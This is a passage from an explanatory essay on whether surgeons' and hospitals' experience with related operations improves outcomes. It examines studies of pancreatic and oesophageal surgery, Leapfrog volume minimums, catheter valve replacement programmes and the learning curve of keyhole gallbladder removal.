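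Modrall and colleagues then grouped the surgeons who did few oesophagectomies by how many other upper-gut operations they did each year. They counted removals of the stomach, with or without the duodenum, repairs of hernias in the diaphragm, and removals of pouches in the wall of the oesophagus. Among surgeons who did the fewest of these, 9.7% of oesophagectomy patients died, compared with 7.1% in the middle group and 4.3% among those who did the most. The last rate is close to the 3.8% for surgeons who did oesophagectomies often.

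These operations have more in common with oesophagectomy than liver surgery has with pancreaticoduodenectomy. A surgeon who removes the oesophagus usually shapes the stomach into a tube to replace it, and operates around the opening in the diaphragm that hernia surgeons repair. This greater similarity could be why experience with related operations seemed to close almost the whole gap.

Two features of the data could also make the gap look smaller than it was. Sheetz and colleagues point out that the sample holds only some of each surgeon's cases. Some surgeons who appeared to do few oesophagectomies may therefore have done many that the sample missed, most likely those with a busy upper-gut practice. Modrall and colleagues also put all the surgeons with few oesophagectomies into one group, so their figures cannot show whether related work helps a surgeon who does almost none. They concluded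 that it would be premature to restrict surgeons based on the number of oesophagectomies alone. Their results support this conclusion for surgeons with a large upper-gut practice, but give no reason to relax the limit for the others, 9.7% of whose patients died.

### When a surgeon's other work counts against them

In both of these studies, surgeons did better with more of certain other work. The researchers behind *Surgeon specialization and operative mortality in United States* found that other work went with worse results. They used records from Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older Americans, for 695,987 patients of 25,152 surgeons from 2008 to 2013. They looked at four operations on the heart and arteries and four for cancer, and measured how specialised each surgeon was in an operation by its share of the surgeon's work:

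specialisation = times the surgeon did this operation ÷ all the surgeon's operations

For six of the eight operations, patients of the most specialised quarter of surgeons were less likely to die within 30 days than patients of the least specialised quarter, after allowing for how many times each surgeon had done the operation. Their risk of death was 15% lower for coronary bypass, 28% lower for both lung removal and clearing the artery in the neck, 41% lower for bladder removal, 42% lower for repair of the abdominal aorta and 46% lower for heart valve replacement. That meant between 3 fewer deaths per thousand patients for the neck operation and 28 fewer for the aortic repair.

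The paper illustrates the idea with two hypothetical surgeons. One does 20 operations, all of them valve replacements, and the other does 100, of which 40 are valve replacements. The patient should choose the second surgeon if the number of valve replacements matters more, and the first if repetition without switching between tasks matters more. The researchers estimated how the share of a surgeon's operations that are of one type affects results when the number of that type is equal, and did not compare pairs like this one. Their estimate would favour a surgeon who does 40 operations, all valve replacements, over one who does 40 valve replacements out of 100 operations.

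Of the original two surgeons, the first had done the operation in 20 out of 20 cases, while the second had done it 40 times but as a smaller share of their work. For valve replacement, death rates differed more between the most and least specialised quarters than between the quarters with the highest and lowest numbers, which gives some support to choosing the first surgeon. For coronary bypass, the number mattered more, so a patient would probably do better with the second.

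With the number of valve replacements fixed at 40, a surgeon's share can fall only if the surgeon does more of something else. The Medicare researchers were therefore measuring, in effect, what happens when a surgeon adds other work of any kind, and they found that results got worse. This seems to contradict the finding that related operations help, but a surgeon's other work can be either related or unrelated:

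log(odds of death) = a + b × (focal cases) + c × (related cases) + d × (unrelated cases)

The pancreatic and oesophageal results suggest that related operations reduce deaths. The Medicare researchers estimated a single combined effect for related and unrelated operations, which for rare operations mostly reflects the unrelated ones. In the pancreatic study, 86% of the surgeons' 176,043 patients had neither a pancreaticoduodenectomy nor a related operation. If unrelated work is associated with more deaths and related work with fewer, the combined effect can easily appear harmful.

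Suppose one surgeon does 4 pancreaticoduodenectomies and 16 liver operations a year, and another does 4 pancreaticoduodenectomies and 196 operations on hernias, gallbladders and bowels. Pancreaticoduodenectomies make up 20% of the first surgeon's work and 2% of the second's, so the first ranks higher on both measures. The measures disagree only when the extra work is related. If the first surgeon does 36 liver operations instead of 16, the share falls to 10%, which is worse on the Medicare measure but better on the one used by Sheetz and colleagues. Neither group fitted an equation with separate terms for related and unrelated work. The Medicare researchers left later studies to test whether specialising in similar operations has spillover effects.

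The studies also overlap little. Pancreatic removal and oesophagectomy, the two operations with evidence on related cases, were also the only two of the eight for which the Medicare researchers found no statistically significant effect of specialisation. Each had fewer than 11,000 patients. For oesophagectomy, the estimated reduction in deaths was 48%, the largest of all eight, and it became statistically significant when the researchers treated the operation's share of a surgeon's work as a continuous scale instead of dividing it into quarters. Specialisation therefore probably does matter for oesophagectomy, but whether it matters for pancreatic removal remains an open question. Oesophageal surgeons are seldom very specialised anyway. On average, the operation made up 6% of their work.

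### Practice or selection

Unlike Kc and Staats's study, these three compared different surgeons with one another, so their results are more open to the objection that good surgeons attract more work. If doctors send liver patients to the most skilful surgeon in town, that surgeon will have many related cases and a low death rate after pancreaticoduodenectomy, even if the liver operations taught nothing useful.

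The Medicare researchers tried to deal with this by including a random effect for each surgeon, to allow for some surgeons being better than others. This method relies on the assumption that a surgeon's unmeasured skill is unrelated to how specialised the surgeon is, which may be false. A surgeon with excellent results in valve replacement may receive so many valve patients that there is no time for other operations. The researchers accept that they have not established cause and effect, and they do not recommend that surgeons specialise more.

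Related cases may also be a sign of direct practice that is missing from the records. Sheetz and colleagues had no information on surgeons' training or earlier careers. A surgeon who does four pancreaticoduodenectomies a year among many liver operations has quite possibly done dozens more during a fellowship (further specialist training), while a general surgeon who does four a year may never have had that training. The difference in their results would then come from focal experience, but it would appear in the analysis as a benefit of related experience.

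Two other sources make this plausible. Annecchiarico and colleagues describe an analysis of 1,003 pancreaticoduodenectomies at one busy institution, where surgeons who had already done at least 50 had fewer complications. Among these experienced surgeons, those who did fewer each year had results comparable with those who did more. Yearly counts would leave out most of that experience. *Practice Patterns and Outcomes Among Surgical Oncology Fellowship Graduates* compared fellowship-trained cancer surgeons at different stages of their careers. According to a companion article, *ASO Author Reflections*, 676 of them did 11,746 complex cancer operations on Medicare patients between 2016 and 2021, mostly on the pancreas. Within 90 days, 7.2% of patients had died when the surgeon was in the first seven years of practice, compared with 6.5% when the surgeon had practised for 15 years or more, a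 difference that was not statistically significant. Surgeons seem to finish a fellowship with most of the skill they will have later, though those with poor results may also have given up complex operations before their fifteenth year.

The patients may also differ. Sheetz and colleagues had no data on tumour size or earlier operations in the same area. A surgeon with little liver and pancreas experience might accept a patient whom a more experienced one would turn down. If so, the patients' risk depends partly on the surgeon's judgement, and knowing when not to operate could be one of the skills that carry over from related work.

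A hospital can use counts of related operations to pick out safe surgeons, whether or not those operations caused the skill. But if it tells an inexperienced surgeon to do 27 more liver operations a year and then expects safe pancreaticoduodenectomies, it is assuming that the practice itself improves safety. None of the three studies supports using the counts this way.

### What the rules count

Under Leapfrog Group's *2026 Leapfrog Hospital Survey* (2026), hospitals count a surgeon's cases from a fixed list of procedure codes for each operation, with no general allowance for related cases. A surgeon's cases at other hospitals count in full, although in Massachusetts, beating-heart operations done at other hospitals did not seem to help. When two surgeons operate together, only one can count the case. Newly trained surgeons get 24 months to build up their numbers, and hospitals can leave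 out surgeons who do the operation only in emergencies.

In practice some related work counts towards the minimum, because the lists define each operation broadly. The pancreatic list covers removal of the duodenum or any part of the pancreas, but not liver surgery. A surgeon who has removed the tail of the pancreas ten times and done no pancreaticoduodenectomies therefore meets the minimum of 10, while one who has done nine pancreaticoduodenectomies and 60 liver operations does not. Yet the results of Sheetz and colleagues suggest that the second surgeon would be the safer choice for a tumour in the head of the pancreas.

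Leapfrog's list of oesophageal operations includes complete removal of the stomach. Hospitals can ignore the diagnosis when they count a surgeon's cases, so a stomach removed for stomach cancer counts towards the seven oesophageal operations. Leapfrog therefore already accepts one of the substitutes for oesophagectomy that Modrall and colleagues proposed.

The minimum numbers have a weak basis. *Relationship between surgeon volume and outcomes* (Morche, Mathes and Pieper, 2016) brought together 32 systematic reviews of 15 operations and conditions. Most of the reviews pointed to better results when surgeons operated more often, but the paper concluded that the evidence was not enough to recommend any particular minimum. Annecchiarico and colleagues report that researchers have commonly set the threshold for pancreatic surgeons somewhere between 4 and 12 pancreaticoduodenectomies a year. *Reproducibility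 and Consistency of Methods to Define Hospital-Level Procedural Volume Thresholds* reports published cut-offs for hospitals ranging from 5 to 125 pancreatic removals a year, and notes that Leapfrog relies on expert consensus to define a high-volume centre.

Researchers used Medicare claims for 516,392 cancer patients from 2005 to 2016 to compare hospitals that met Leapfrog's surgical volume standards with hospitals that did not. They found no statistically significant difference in deaths after oesophageal, lung or rectal operations, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Surgical volume standards not linked to better outcomes for some procedures*.

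Stricter limits would also mean that some patients had to travel further or go without surgery. Annecchiarico and colleagues cite an estimate that 38.3% of Americans live more than 90 minutes from a hospital that does many pancreatic operations. Leapfrog responds that in California, more than 70% of patients who had cancer surgery at a hospital doing few such operations were within 50 miles of one that did more.

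A minimum number of operations per surgeon would affect a smaller share of patients than of surgeons. The 185 surgeons who averaged more than two pancreaticoduodenectomies a year must have done over half of the operations, according to Sheetz and colleagues' own counts, although their paper says that surgeons doing fewer than two a year perform most of them. A minimum of three a year would have affected fewer than half of the patients while excluding more than 80% of the surgeons, and related experience helped the excluded surgeons least.

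Leapfrog may soon have to consider whether related operations should count towards a shared minimum. Hospitals and surgery centres have asked it to combine its separate minimums for hip and knee replacements, now 25 each per surgeon, into a single standard. Its 2026 survey includes an optional question on whether a hospital has surgeons who do both operations, but Leapfrog will not score or publish the answers.

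## Hospitals that are good at operations they seldom do

Among surgeons who did one or two pancreaticoduodenectomies a year, experience with liver operations seemed to make up for the lack of practice. This apparent benefit disappeared when Sheetz and colleagues accounted for how many pancreaticoduodenectomies the whole hospital did. The result suggests looking at the people who work with the surgeon. Anaesthetists, ward nurses and intensive care doctors look after patients recovering from many kinds of operation, so a hospital could carry experience from one operation to another even if its surgeons did not.

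### Five operations in Ontario

Urbach and Baxter (2004), in *Does it matter what a hospital is “high volume” for?*, used the records of 31,632 patients in Ontario, Canada, who had one of five major operations between April 1994 and March 1999. The operations were oesophagectomy, pancreaticoduodenectomy, removal of part of the colon or rectum for cancer, removal of a lung or one of its lobes for cancer, and repair of an aneurysm (a bulge that may burst) in the main artery of the abdomen.

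For each operation, Urbach and Baxter divided the hospitals into those that did it more often and those that did it less often, with about half of the patients in each group. They compared the patients' odds of dying within 30 days, allowing for age, sex and other illnesses. They then repeated the comparison four times on the same patients, each time grouping the hospitals by how often they did one of the other four operations. They said nobody had done this before.

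Urbach and Baxter's table of results has a row for each operation that patients had and a column for each operation used to sort the hospitals. The figures are odds ratios for death in busy hospitals compared with less busy ones.

| Deaths after | Sorted by oesophagectomy | Sorted by colorectal removal | Sorted by pancreatico-duodenectomy | Sorted by lung removal | Sorted by aneurysm repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
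| Oesophagectomy | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Colorectal removal | 0.97 | 0.98 | 1.06 | 1.00 | 1.10 |
| Pancreaticoduodenectomy | 0.48* | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.36* | 0.75 |
| Lung removal | 0.64* | 0.62* | 0.88 | 0.64* | 0.90 |
| Aneurysm repair | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.64* | 0.62* |

An asterisk marks a result whose 95% confidence interval, the range of true values that fit the data reasonably well, lies entirely below 1.

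The pancreatic row is the surprising one. In hospitals that did many pancreaticoduodenectomies, the odds of death after that operation were 24% lower, but the interval runs from 56% lower to 32% higher. In hospitals that did many lung removals, the odds of death after the same operation were 64% lower, with an interval from 77% to 43% lower.

Urbach and Baxter call the relation with lung surgery "much stronger", which overstates the evidence. Only 66 of the 686 pancreatic patients died. When Urbach and Baxter sorted hospitals by pancreatic volume, 38 of these deaths were in low-volume hospitals and 28 in high-volume ones. When they sorted by lung volume, the split was 47 and 19. The two splits differ by only nine deaths, and the confidence intervals overlap. Hospitals with busy lung units very probably did have better pancreatic results, but it is much less certain that lung volume predicted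 those results better than pancreatic volume did.

The colorectal and oesophagectomy rows have no asterisks. Colorectal patients probably gained little from a busy hospital. Their row is based on 713 deaths among 18,898 patients, and all its estimates are close to 1. The interval for the hospital's own colorectal volume is 0.83 to 1.16, which rules out a large benefit. It is unclear whether oesophagectomy patients gained. Every estimate in their row is between 0.54 and 0.64, which would be a large benefit if it were real, but there were only 82 deaths and all five intervals include 1.

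Even if hospital volume made no difference, about one interval in 25 would exclude 1 by chance. Seven do, and in five of those seven the volume is for a different operation from the one the patients had. Some of these results repeat each other, though. Sorting oesophagectomy patients by lung volume or by oesophagectomy volume gives exactly the same counts of patients and deaths, and the same is true of lung patients. The two methods evidently picked out the same hospitals, which is unsurprising because the same chest surgeons often do both operations.

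Urbach and Baxter also tested the volume of one operation at a time. To compare the value of the two kinds of experience, they would have needed to put both volumes in one equation, as Kc and Staats did for heart surgeons. Hospitals that do many of one operation tend to do many of the other, so the figure of 0.36 combines any effect of experience in lung surgery with some of the effect of experience in pancreatic surgery.

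### What a busy lung unit might do for a pancreatic patient

Staff may learn something from lung patients that they can use for pancreatic patients. This would be transfer in the ordinary sense, and it should be greatest between the operations that have most in common. The Ontario figures don't show that pattern. Colorectal surgeons, unlike lung surgeons, join cut ends of bowel together, which resembles the most dangerous part of a pancreaticoduodenectomy. Yet colorectal volume had a weak relation with pancreatic deaths (0.86, with an interval of 0.49 to 1.50). If staff did learn something useful, they probably learned it outside the operating theatre, for example how to recognise on the ward that a patient is starting to bleed.

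Another possibility is that a hospital with a large lung unit has staff and facilities that also help pancreatic patients. Urbach and Baxter mention intensive care units with full-time specialists, facilities for reopening blocked coronary arteries, and interventional radiology, in which doctors treat problems such as internal bleeding with instruments guided by X-ray. The benefit would look like transfer in the statistics, but it would not come from anything learned in the lung operations. The hospital's first pancreatic patient would already have it, and another hundred lung operations would not increase it.

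Shared resources should also affect whether patients survive a complication more than whether they have one. Good intensive care does little to prevent a surgical join from leaking, but it can keep a patient alive after the leak. A review, *Volume-Outcome Relationship in Surgical and Cardiac Transcatheter Interventions*, describes an analysis of 120,000 Medicare patients who had a valve replacement, a coronary bypass or an aneurysm repair in 2005 and 2006. The number of operations a hospital did was more closely related to the death rate among patients with complications than to the complication rate. According to the blog Healthcare Economist, Ghaferi, Birkmeyer and Dimick (2009) found something similar when they compared hospitals by death rate. Complications were about as common in the hospitals with the highest death rates as in those with the lowest, but patients who had them were much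 more likely to die in the former.

These findings fit the shared-resources account well but do not prove it, since rescuing patients is also a skill that improves with practice. The colorectal results are hard to explain on this account. About 3.8% of colorectal patients died, close to the 4.2% of lung and aneurysm patients, so a good intensive care unit had plenty of patients to save, but busy hospitals did not save more of them.

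Large hospitals may also differ from small ones in ways that have nothing to do with practice or equipment. Doctors send patients to hospitals with a good reputation, and city teaching hospitals may get healthier patients or better staff. In that case, doing more operations would not change a hospital's results. Urbach (2004), in *Volume and Outcome in Healthcare*, notes that the few researchers who had followed the same hospitals as their volumes rose or fell did not find the expected change in outcomes. That is evidence against practice as the main cause, but it doesn't distinguish between equipment and reputation, since neither changes much when a hospital does ten more operations a year.

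Urbach and Baxter do not think overlap between busy hospitals can explain everything, mainly because of their results for oesophagectomy. Hospitals that did many oesophagectomies were not especially likely to do many colorectal operations. The correlation between the two volumes was 0.17, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Yet the odds ratio for death after oesophagectomy was almost the same whichever volume they used, 0.60 or 0.64. If colorectal volume were only a stand-in for oesophagectomy volume, it should have been a much worse predictor.

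The argument is weaker than it looks. The dividing line for oesophagectomy was 8.8 operations a year, so the 285 patients on the busy side must have come from six hospitals or fewer. We can learn little from a correlation across all of Ontario's hospitals about whether those few also had busy bowel surgeons. The less busy group had 51 deaths among 328 patients under one way of sorting and 52 among 329 under the other, as we would expect if both had picked mostly the same hospitals. With so few large hospitals, nearly anything they have in common will predict who survives.

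### American hospitals

Allareddy, Allareddy and Konety (2007), in *Specificity of procedure volume and in-hospital mortality association*, ran a similar test on a national American sample of hospital records from 2000 to 2003. They compared hospitals that met the Leapfrog Group's minimum volumes with those that did not for five procedures: coronary bypass, the reopening of coronary arteries by catheter (a thin tube passed through a blood vessel), aneurysm repair, pancreatic removal and oesophagectomy. For all five, patients were more likely to die in hospitals below the minimum. But hospitals that did enough pancreatic or oesophageal operations had no better results for heart and aneurysm patients, and vice versa. They concluded that the benefit of volume is largely specific to the procedure.

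The two teams mostly tested different pairs of operations, so this result does not flatly contradict the Ontario ones. Allareddy and colleagues compared the two cancer operations with the three procedures on arteries. The Ontario table has four comparisons of that kind, between aneurysm repair and the operations on the pancreas and oesophagus, and none of them has an asterisk either. Every clear Ontario result linking one operation to another involves lung surgery or oesophagectomy, which was done at much the same hospitals as lung surgery. The American study did not include lung surgery.

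The American team adjusted for characteristics of both the patient and the hospital, while Urbach and Baxter adjusted only for those of the patient. Adjusting for both is normally an improvement. But if pancreatic patients die less often in large hospitals because intensive care there is better, adjusting for size would remove part of the benefit the researchers were looking for. The remaining effect of volume would then look more specific to the procedure than it is.

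Some researchers doubt that the number of times a hospital does an operation is a good measure of how well it does that operation. In *Hospital procedure volume should not be used as a measure of surgical quality*, an analysis of 261,412 American patients from 2008, this number did not predict deaths from the operation once the researchers used a stricter statistical model. If this is right, there may be little benefit from doing one operation often to carry over to others.

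A count of pooled operations can still be a useful guide. *Hospital Volume and Operative Mortality in Pancreaticoduodenectomy and Hepatectomy*, a Japanese analysis from 2026, covers 47,088 pancreaticoduodenectomies and 27,358 major liver operations. It counted each hospital's advanced liver, bile duct and pancreatic operations together. Deaths after both kinds of operation fell as that total rose, then levelled off once it reached about 50 operations a year. Because the analysis used only the total, it does not show how a hospital with 45 liver operations and 5 pancreaticoduodenectomies compares with one that has the opposite mix.

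*Broadening Focus* (Clark and Huckman, 2012) draws on the study of firms, where the usual argument for specialising is that it simplifies work and builds expertise, and the usual argument for breadth is that different activities can share resources. It found that heart patients did better in hospitals that also specialised in related fields, and that specialising in heart care was associated with a larger gain in hospitals that also had strong related departments. This suggests that related work makes work in the main specialty more valuable but cannot replace it. The results for pancreatic surgeons were similar, since liver operations helped those who already did several pancreaticoduodenectomies a year.

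Clark, Kuppuswamy and Staats (2018) argue in *Goal Relatedness and Learning* that a hospital is likely to learn more slowly from its experience when its activities draw on the same knowledge but have different goals.

### Starting a new heart valve operation

Ontario's hospitals had all done the operations in question, though some did them rarely. A stricter test is how well hospitals perform an operation that none of their staff have done before, as when American hospitals began replacing aortic valves by catheter in about 2011. For decades surgeons had replaced a narrowed valve by opening the chest, stopping the heart and sewing in a new one. With a catheter, doctors usually pass a folded valve up from the groin and expand it inside the old one.

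American hospitals need related experience before they open a catheter valve programme. Medicare requires at least 50 open-heart operations in the previous year, and a 2018 expert consensus recommended 40 surgical valve replacements and 300 coronary procedures by catheter. Both kinds of experience plausibly matter, since the new operation uses cardiologists' catheter techniques to treat a disease that surgeons treat.

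*Association Between Hospital Surgical Aortic Valve Replacement Volume and Transcatheter Aortic Valve Replacement Outcomes* (Mao, Redberg and colleagues, 2018) covers 60,538 catheter replacements in 438 hospitals from the end of 2011 to 2015. Doing many surgical replacements (97 or more a year) was not by itself associated with better catheter results. At hospitals that did many of both, catheter patients had 23% lower odds of dying within 30 days than at hospitals that did few of either, and 19% lower odds than at hospitals that did many surgical but few catheter replacements. Dividing the two odds ratios, 0.77 by 0.81, gives about 0.95, so patients at hospitals that did many surgical but few catheter replacements had roughly 5% lower odds of dying than patients at hospitals that did few of either, a difference too small to tell from chance.

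Surgical experience did help indirectly, because hospitals that did many surgical replacements had the patients to get more practice at the catheter operation. They took it up earlier and their caseloads grew faster, with a median of 32 cases in the first year against 19 at other hospitals, and 118 against 54 in the fourth.

Kundi, Popma and Khabbaz (2019), in *Association of Hospital Surgical Aortic Valve Replacement Quality*, studied much the same Medicare patients but looked at how well the hospitals had done the old operation instead of how often. They divided 519 hospitals into quarters by their death rate for surgical replacement before the catheter method arrived. In the quarter with the best surgical record, 4.6% of catheter patients died within 30 days, compared with 5.6% in the quarter with the worst. After adjustment, the odds of death were 23% higher in the worst quarter (confidence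 interval 7 to 40%).

Good results carried over to operations the hospitals seldom did, but long experience did not. This fits better with hospitals differing in lasting ways, such as the quality of their nursing or how carefully they choose patients, than with hospitals learning something from each case. The effect was modest, about one death in every hundred patients, and the second-best quarter of hospitals did no better or worse than the best after adjustment.

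Gandjian, Verma and colleagues (2022), in *Influence of center surgical aortic valve volume on outcomes of transcatheter aortic valve replacement*, compared deaths after catheter valve replacement at American hospitals that did many and few surgical valve replacements. Among an estimated 181,740 patients, surgical volume made no clear difference from 2012 to 2015 (an odds ratio of 0.94), but from 2016 to 2018 patients in hospitals with high surgical volume had 17% lower odds of death. If surgical practice prepares a hospital for its first catheter cases, the benefit should be greatest at the start. The later difference was also only just statistically significant, and Gandjian and colleagues drew the line between high and low volume where it best fitted the deaths, which tends to exaggerate a difference. However, they left out patients who needed emergency open surgery during the catheter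 procedure, whom an experienced surgical team could help most, so they may have missed some of the benefit.

Surgical volume seems to have mattered more in China. In *Impact of surgical aortic valve and coronary intervention volume*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied only the first 125 catheter valve replacements at each hospital from 2016 to 2021, 8,314 in all. They counted discharges against medical advice together with deaths, because Chinese families often take dying patients home. In hospitals that did fewer than 40 surgical valve replacements a year, 6.4% of patients died or left against medical advice, compared with 4.0% elsewhere. After adjustment for the number of catheter cases and other factors, the odds were 45% higher in the hospitals that did fewer surgical replacements.

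Every ten additional catheter cases were associated with about 5% lower odds, so a hospital would need roughly 70 more cases to make up for the lack of a busy surgical programme. If this is transfer, it is a good deal of it. Zhang and colleagues suggest that experienced surgeons choose patients better, that their hospitals have experienced anaesthetists and intensive care staff, and that they can operate at once if something goes wrong. Immediate surgery can explain only a little of the difference, because between 0.3% and 0.7% of catheter patients elsewhere have needed emergency open surgery, while the gap between the two groups of Chinese hospitals was 2.4 percentage points.

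They also report that experience with coronary catheters made no significant difference, and suggest that this skill is now widespread in China. But only 224 patients were treated in hospitals with little of this experience, and 14 of them died or went home against advice. The estimated odds of either outcome were 36% higher at these hospitals, close to the 45% for surgery, with an interval from 23% lower to 140% higher. There are too few data to conclude that coronary experience does not help.

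*Surgical Aortic Valve Outcomes With Transcatheter Aortic Valve Replacement Hospital Status* (Braasch, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that from 2021 to 2023, 7.3% of patients died within 30 days of surgical aortic valve replacement at American hospitals that did not offer replacement by catheter, compared with 5% at hospitals that offered both. Practice at threading a valve through an artery can hardly teach anyone to sew one in. The difference probably arises because hospitals without a catheter programme, which did only about 4% of the surgical replacements, are weaker in general or operate on patients whom other hospitals would treat by catheter.

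### What a hospital can infer before its first case

A hospital has no results of its own for an operation it has never done. Outside heart surgery, death rates for single operations are unreliable for hospitals as well as for surgeons, so Dimick, Staiger and Birkmeyer (2006), in *Are Mortality Rates for Different Operations Related?*, examined combining the deaths from 11 operations. The valve results of Kundi and colleagues give some reason to trust such a combined record. A hospital that loses few patients after one demanding operation will probably lose somewhat fewer than average after a new one, if both depend on the same wards, specialists and judgement about whom to treat.

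The number of operations, which Medicare and Leapfrog use for their minimums, is a poorer guide because it reflects a hospital's size and location as well as the quality of its care. Strong hospitals also still have a learning curve. In the Chinese data as a whole, the modelled rate of death or discharge against advice fell from 5.8% at a hospital's first catheter case to 3.2% at its 125th. The odds fell by about 3% for every ten cases in hospitals with busy surgical programmes and by 7% in the others, which is consistent with the busier hospitals having had less to learn at the start. But neither slope is distinguishable from zero on its own, and the better-prepared hospitals still seem to have had worse results with their early patients than with their later ones.

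## Experienced surgeons and the first keyhole gallbladder operations

Most surgeons who took up keyhole gallbladder removal around 1990 had been doing the open operation for years. They faced no rule like the one that requires American hospitals to have a record of open-heart surgery before they start replacing valves by catheter.

The gallbladder is a small pouch under the liver that stores bile. A short tube, the cystic duct, connects it to the common bile duct, which carries bile from the liver to the bowel. To remove a gallbladder that is making stones, the surgeon cuts the cystic duct and leaves the common bile duct intact. Damage to the common bile duct is the main serious complication. Bile then leaks into the abdomen or cannot drain from the liver, and most patients need surgery to rebuild the duct.

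For about a century surgeons removed the gallbladder through a cut three to six inches long, and patients could spend a week in hospital. In the keyhole version (laparoscopic cholecystectomy), they inflate the abdomen with gas and work through three or four half-inch cuts, one of them for a camera. Patients are usually back to normal within a week. According to Tang's history of the operation, *Technological Change in “Ordinary Medicine”* (2020), surgeons in the United States and Canada were using the keyhole method for at least 80% of gallbladder removals by 1993, four years after the first report of it in an academic journal.

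### Weekend courses

The rush began at two American conferences in 1989, where the operation's developers showed videos of it on the trade stands. The videos made it look easier than it was. Douglas Olsen, one of the developers, told Tang that four or five of the early surgical clips flew across the abdomen for every one that worked, and that his team edited out the failures. Patients learned of the operation from newspapers and hospital advertisements, and some put off surgery or travelled to another state to have it. A surgeon in Ozark, Alabama, lost patients to a hospital in the next town while he waited for a training place and instruments.

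An estimated 15,000 American surgeons trained in the operation between 1990 and 1992 (Deziel, 1995, in *Laparoscopic General Surgery*). Most took a course of one to three days, with lectures and some practice on pieces of chicken or live pigs. A two-day course in Nashville cost $3,000. One instrument manufacturer paid the fees for any empty places on a course that used its products, and sent its sales staff to recruit surgeons.

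Tang argues that what surgeons did after the course mattered more than the course. Some practised with gynaecologists, who had used keyhole instruments for years, or asked one to assist at the first few operations. Others started almost at once. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania asked surgeons who had taken up the operation in 1989 or early 1990 how they had trained. They found that 35% had never assisted at one before doing their first, and 58% did their first without help from a more experienced colleague. The researchers suggested that many surgeons did not think of seeking more training because most new operations are small variations on old ones. Jacques Périssat, a French pioneer of the technique, remembered surgeons who felt ready to start the next day because they had done "more than 3,000 open cholecystectomies".

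### What the open operation had not taught them

Those surgeons were right that the anatomy and the aim had stayed the same. Gibbs and Auerbach describe what had changed in *Learning Curves for New Procedures*, a chapter of a 2001 patient-safety review for the US government. The surgeon sees the inside of the abdomen as a flat, magnified picture on a screen and has to work out the depth. The surgeon also works from outside the body with long, narrow instruments, so even a familiar task such as stitching feels different. The surgeon's hands never touch the tissue, which Gibbs and Auerbach consider the main reason keyhole surgery is hard to learn.

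A surgeon with 3,000 open operations therefore knew which structures to look for and which to cut, but had learned to find them partly by feel. The old skill was still fully useful in the 3 to 5% of operations, by Deziel's figures, in which the surgeon had to abandon the keyhole method and open the abdomen, most often because the anatomy was unclear. In 1990 the American College of Surgeons recommended that only surgeons qualified to do the open operation should do the keyhole one. According to *Surgical societies seek control of the “laparoscopic revolution”* (Tang, 2021), one worry was that doctors in other specialties, who already used similar instruments, would start removing gallbladders without being able to deal with the complications.

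Early results were worse than those of open surgery. Surgeons had injured the bile duct in 0.1 to 0.2% of open operations. *Complications of laparoscopic cholecystectomy* (1993), which surveyed the heads of surgery at 1,750 American hospitals about 77,604 keyhole operations, reported a rate of 0.6%, with a lower rate at hospitals that had done more than 100 of them. Surgeons also damaged the bowel in 0.14% of patients and blood vessels in 0.25%. Gibbs and Auerbach think the true rates were higher, because people reporting on their own departments tend to miss or leave out complications.

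### The first thirty patients

Moore and Bennett (1995), in *The learning curve for laparoscopic cholecystectomy*, studied 8,839 keyhole operations by 55 members of the Southern Surgeons Club, an American group. Thirteen of the surgeons caused 15 bile duct injuries, and 90% of them happened within a surgeon's first 30 operations. Moore and Bennett used a model to estimate that the risk of an injury was 1.7% in a surgeon's first operation and 0.17% in the fiftieth.

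The first 30 operations by each of the 55 surgeons total at most 1,650, so 13 or 14 injuries among them is about one in every 120 patients. There were only one or two injuries among the other 7,200 or so patients. This difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, so the early patients were clearly at greater risk.

The shape of the curve is much less certain. A risk of 1.7% in each of 55 first operations amounts to about one injury in total, so the 1.7% comes from the model, not from a count of first cases. The 90% may also come from the model, since 90% of 15 injuries is 13.5, and Gibbs and Auerbach describe it as a prediction. If the same surgeons could repeat the whole series, they might well cause 10 injuries or 20 by chance.

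Gibbs and Auerbach cite a Belgian survey with more injuries that supports the general pattern but shows a smaller fall in risk. Surgeons injured the bile duct in 1.3% of operations when they had done fewer than 50, and in 0.35% after that. The risk fell to about a quarter of its earlier level, compared with a tenth in Moore and Bennett's model.

Even the Belgian surgeons' early rate was several times the usual rate for the open operation. To show negative transfer, a study would have to compare them with equally trained surgeons who had never removed a gallbladder by the open method, not with their own earlier record.

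### Veterans and trainees

The closest thing to that comparison is a study, cited by Gibbs and Auerbach, of attending surgeons (fully qualified) and chief residents (in their last year of training) who were learning the keyhole operation. The two groups had similar adverse event rates, although the residents had far less operative experience and more complicated patients. Similarly, in the Southern Surgeons Club, older surgeons did not learn significantly faster or slower than younger ones.

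A fair conclusion is that the first few years of open surgery gave surgeons most of what would carry over to keyhole surgery, and that another decade added little. Chief residents have already spent years operating, so their results don't show that open surgery taught nothing useful. They also usually have a senior surgeon beside them, who may have prevented some of their mistakes. With only 15 injuries, Moore and Bennett could not have detected a modest effect of age in either direction.

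*Bile duct injury during laparoscopic cholecystectomy* (Archer and colleagues, 2001) made a larger comparison, using an anonymous questionnaire that 1,661 of 3,657 American surgeons answered. Among those who had finished their training between 1980 and 1990 and learned the keyhole operation afterwards, as practising surgeons, 37.6% had injured at least one patient's bile duct. The figure was 26.5% among those who had finished between 1992 and 1998 and learned it during training.

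The older surgeons had been in practice longer, 13.6 years on average against 5.4, so they had had more chances to injure a patient. But after allowing for the number of keyhole operations each surgeon had done, Archer and colleagues still found the older group 39% more likely to report an injury and 58% more likely to report two or more. Up to ten years of independent open surgery had not made up for learning the new method late. The reason was probably their keyhole training rather than bad habits from open surgery. Many of them had learned on short courses with early equipment, while by the late 1990s trainees typically did more than 50 keyhole gallbladder removals under supervision before they qualified.

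### From the gallbladder to the stomach and bowel

Surgeons who had mastered the keyhole gallbladder operation soon began to use the same instruments for other operations, such as fundoplication, which wraps the top of the stomach around the lower end of the gullet to stop acid reflux. Most of the surgeons who took up keyhole fundoplication already had basic keyhole skills. They still needed 25 to 30 of the new operations to become proficient, compared with 15 to 20 for the gallbladder, according to the studies collected by Gibbs and Auerbach, who conclude from this that skill at one keyhole operation does "not transfer to others".

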